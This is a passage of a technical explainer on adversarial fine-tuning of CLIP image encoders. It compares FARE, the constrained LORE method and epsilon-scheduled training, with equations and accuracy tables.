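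Other work from 2026 changes the texts or the training data. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks made with simple class texts may fail when the model uses richer descriptions, and that training on them gives a less robust encoder. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps CLIP's original training recipe during adversarial fine-tuning. When Cui and colleagues tested it on a ViT-B/16, it reached 57.00% clean and 28.98% robust accuracy at 2/255, better than TeCoA but slightly worse than FARE on both. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE under attacks adapted to each model.

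### LORE: a limit on clean drift

FARE's single term gives the trainer no direct control over clean drift. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, minimise the same loss but add a limit for every image:

$$\lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi_0(x) \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \rho\, \lVert \varphi_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

With ρ = 0.1, the squared drift can be at most a tenth of the squared length of the original embedding. To enforce the limit, they use a Lagrangian, which adds the amount by which an image exceeds its limit, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ(x):

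$$\lVert \varphi(x') - \varphi_0(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda(x)\Big(\lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi_0(x) \rVert_2^2 - \rho\, \lVert \varphi_0(x) \rVert_2^2\Big)$$

A small network computes λ(x) from the original embedding. Training works as follows:

1. Run PGD on each image to move its embedding as far as possible from the original clean one.
2. Take five gradient steps on the encoder to lower the sum above.
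3. Take one step on the small network. This raises λ for images that have drifted too far and lowers it for images within their limit.

Two experiments on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, motivated LORE. In the first, Khodabandeh and colleagues tracked clean accuracy during FARE training at perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Clean accuracy dropped sharply early on, especially at 8/255 and 10/255, as the clean embeddings moved away from the originals. With LORE at ρ = 0.1, clean accuracy stayed higher and steadier, even at 10/255. In the second, they added a fixed penalty on clean drift to FARE and varied its weight. Clean accuracy fell a lot as robustness improved, and LORE gave a better trade-off curve across ten values of ρ.

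With ViT-B/32 and full ImageNet training, the averages over 13 zero-shot datasets also favour LORE. Both attacks ran for 100 steps, and each cell gives clean and robust accuracy:

| Training and test budget | FARE | LORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 60.0% / 35.6% | 60.5% / 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% / 26.7% | 57.0% / 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% / 18.2% | 50.2% / 22.5% |

The gain in clean accuracy grows with the budget, which fits the evidence of instability. The gain in robustness is more surprising, because a limit only removes options and so can't lower the minimum adversarial loss the encoder could reach in principle. Khodabandeh and colleagues suggest that the limit helps training avoid poor solutions.

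Extra training could also explain LORE's gain in robustness. LORE updates the encoder five times on each attacked batch, and both methods ran for the same number of epochs. If FARE made one update per batch, as its usual algorithm does, LORE made five times as many updates. The gain also didn't appear on every encoder. On a small DINOv2 encoder, which learned from images without captions, LORE at 4/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 69.2% to 77.3% but left robust accuracy at about 30%.

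### Why a constraint differs from a fixed weight

If λ were constant, LORE would be FARE plus a fixed penalty on clean drift, because the part containing ρ doesn't depend on the encoder. With a fixed weight such as β, the trainer chooses how much of one loss to give up for a reduction in the other, and learns the resulting drift only after training. LORE instead lets the trainer set the acceptable drift, and adjusts λ during training to try to meet it.

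In a convex problem, every limit has a matching weight, so trying enough weights would find the same solutions. Neural networks aren't convex, and *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple example in which no weight matches the limit. The problem is to minimise cos x for angles between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is 30°, where cos x is 0.87. Replacing the limit with a weight c means minimising cos x + c sin x, which is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one end and never at 30°. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0°, where cos x is 1, higher than necessary.

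Adjusting the weight during training doesn't automatically solve this problem. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer with an adaptive weight, but only when a controller with enough damping updated it. LORE uses plain gradient steps instead, and its theory is based on the dual problem, which finds the lowest loss for each weight and then picks the weight that makes this loss highest. In the example, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.87. LORE therefore has no guarantee of finding solutions that no fixed weight can reach.

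The method's advantage over the fixed penalty in experiments may come more from giving each image its own weight. A single adjustable λ would limit only the average drift, and Khodabandeh and colleagues found that it worked significantly worse. Their comparison with a fixed penalty therefore changes two things at once, making the weight adjustable and giving each image its own.

The practical argument for using a constraint instead of a fixed weight is that it is easier to tune. LORE adapts the labelled version of the problem from *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021), which notes that a good fixed weight depends on the model, losses and dataset, so it transfers poorly between tasks. Ramirez and colleagues cite an example in which half of a network's weights had to be removed. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training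 runs, while a constrained method needed one.

LORE still needs tuning, since Khodabandeh and colleagues used values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.2 for different models and datasets. Setting ρ also doesn't guarantee a minimum clean accuracy. They prove that the limit keeps the change in any cosine similarity below 2√ρ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1. The largest possible change is actually about 0.32, which is still easily enough to alter which class text is closest to an image. The limit also applies to training images and may not hold for new ones.

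Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and accept fixed penalties for preferences. A constraint therefore suits a company that can't let clean accuracy fall below a certain level, but a researcher comparing points on a trade-off curve can reasonably keep using a fixed β.

### Raising the budget gradually

The early drop in clean accuracy with FARE resembles the delayed learning that Ngnawé and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned normally pretrained models with the classic loss. The longer the delay, the more clean accuracy the final model lost (a correlation above 90%).

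Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, changes the budget instead of the loss. For a target budget ε, the budget at epoch t is

$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \epsilon\,\dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \epsilon & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 in a run of 50 epochs. CLIP's image encoders, here with a new output layer in place of the text embeddings, were among the models that failed most badly without it. These are clean accuracies and accuracies under a ten-step attack at 4/255:

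| Encoder and dataset | Fixed budget | Scheduled budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT, aircraft | 5.0% / 3.3% | 69.8% / 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT, Caltech-256 | 31.9% / 15.5% | 74.8% / 46.6% |
| CLIP ViT, cars | 4.9% / 3.0% | 86.7% / 58.6% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, aircraft | 3.1% / 2.5% | 81.7% / 50.7% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Caltech-256 | 61.8% / 42.1% | 81.2% / 52.7% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |

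AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracies, but not enough to explain differences this large. On cars, the scheduled CLIP ConvNeXt beat an adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt fine-tuned at a fixed budget, which had 86.1% clean and 68.4% robust accuracy. But on aircraft and Caltech-256, the adversarially pretrained model was 11 and 14 points more robust.

The gradual rise matters as much as the attack-free start. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched straight from no attack to the full budget, accuracy collapsed and didn't recover unless the switch came early. Raising the budget steadily over all 50 epochs worked almost as well as the three-part schedule. Drawing a random budget each epoch often failed on harder tasks, probably because strong attacks still came too soon.

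The schedule gave higher clean accuracy than the fixed budget in all 30 combinations of six normally pretrained backbones and five datasets, at both 4/255 and 8/255. The fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 cases at 4/255 but in only 2 at 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues summarise such trade-offs with expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. The schedule scored higher on this measure in all 60 comparisons. Expected robustness suits settings where attacks vary in strength, but it gives little weight to an attacker who always uses the full budget.

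The schedule can remove some of the robustness that a backbone gained in pretraining. On aircraft at 4/255, it raised the robust ConvNeXt's clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 12.3 points.
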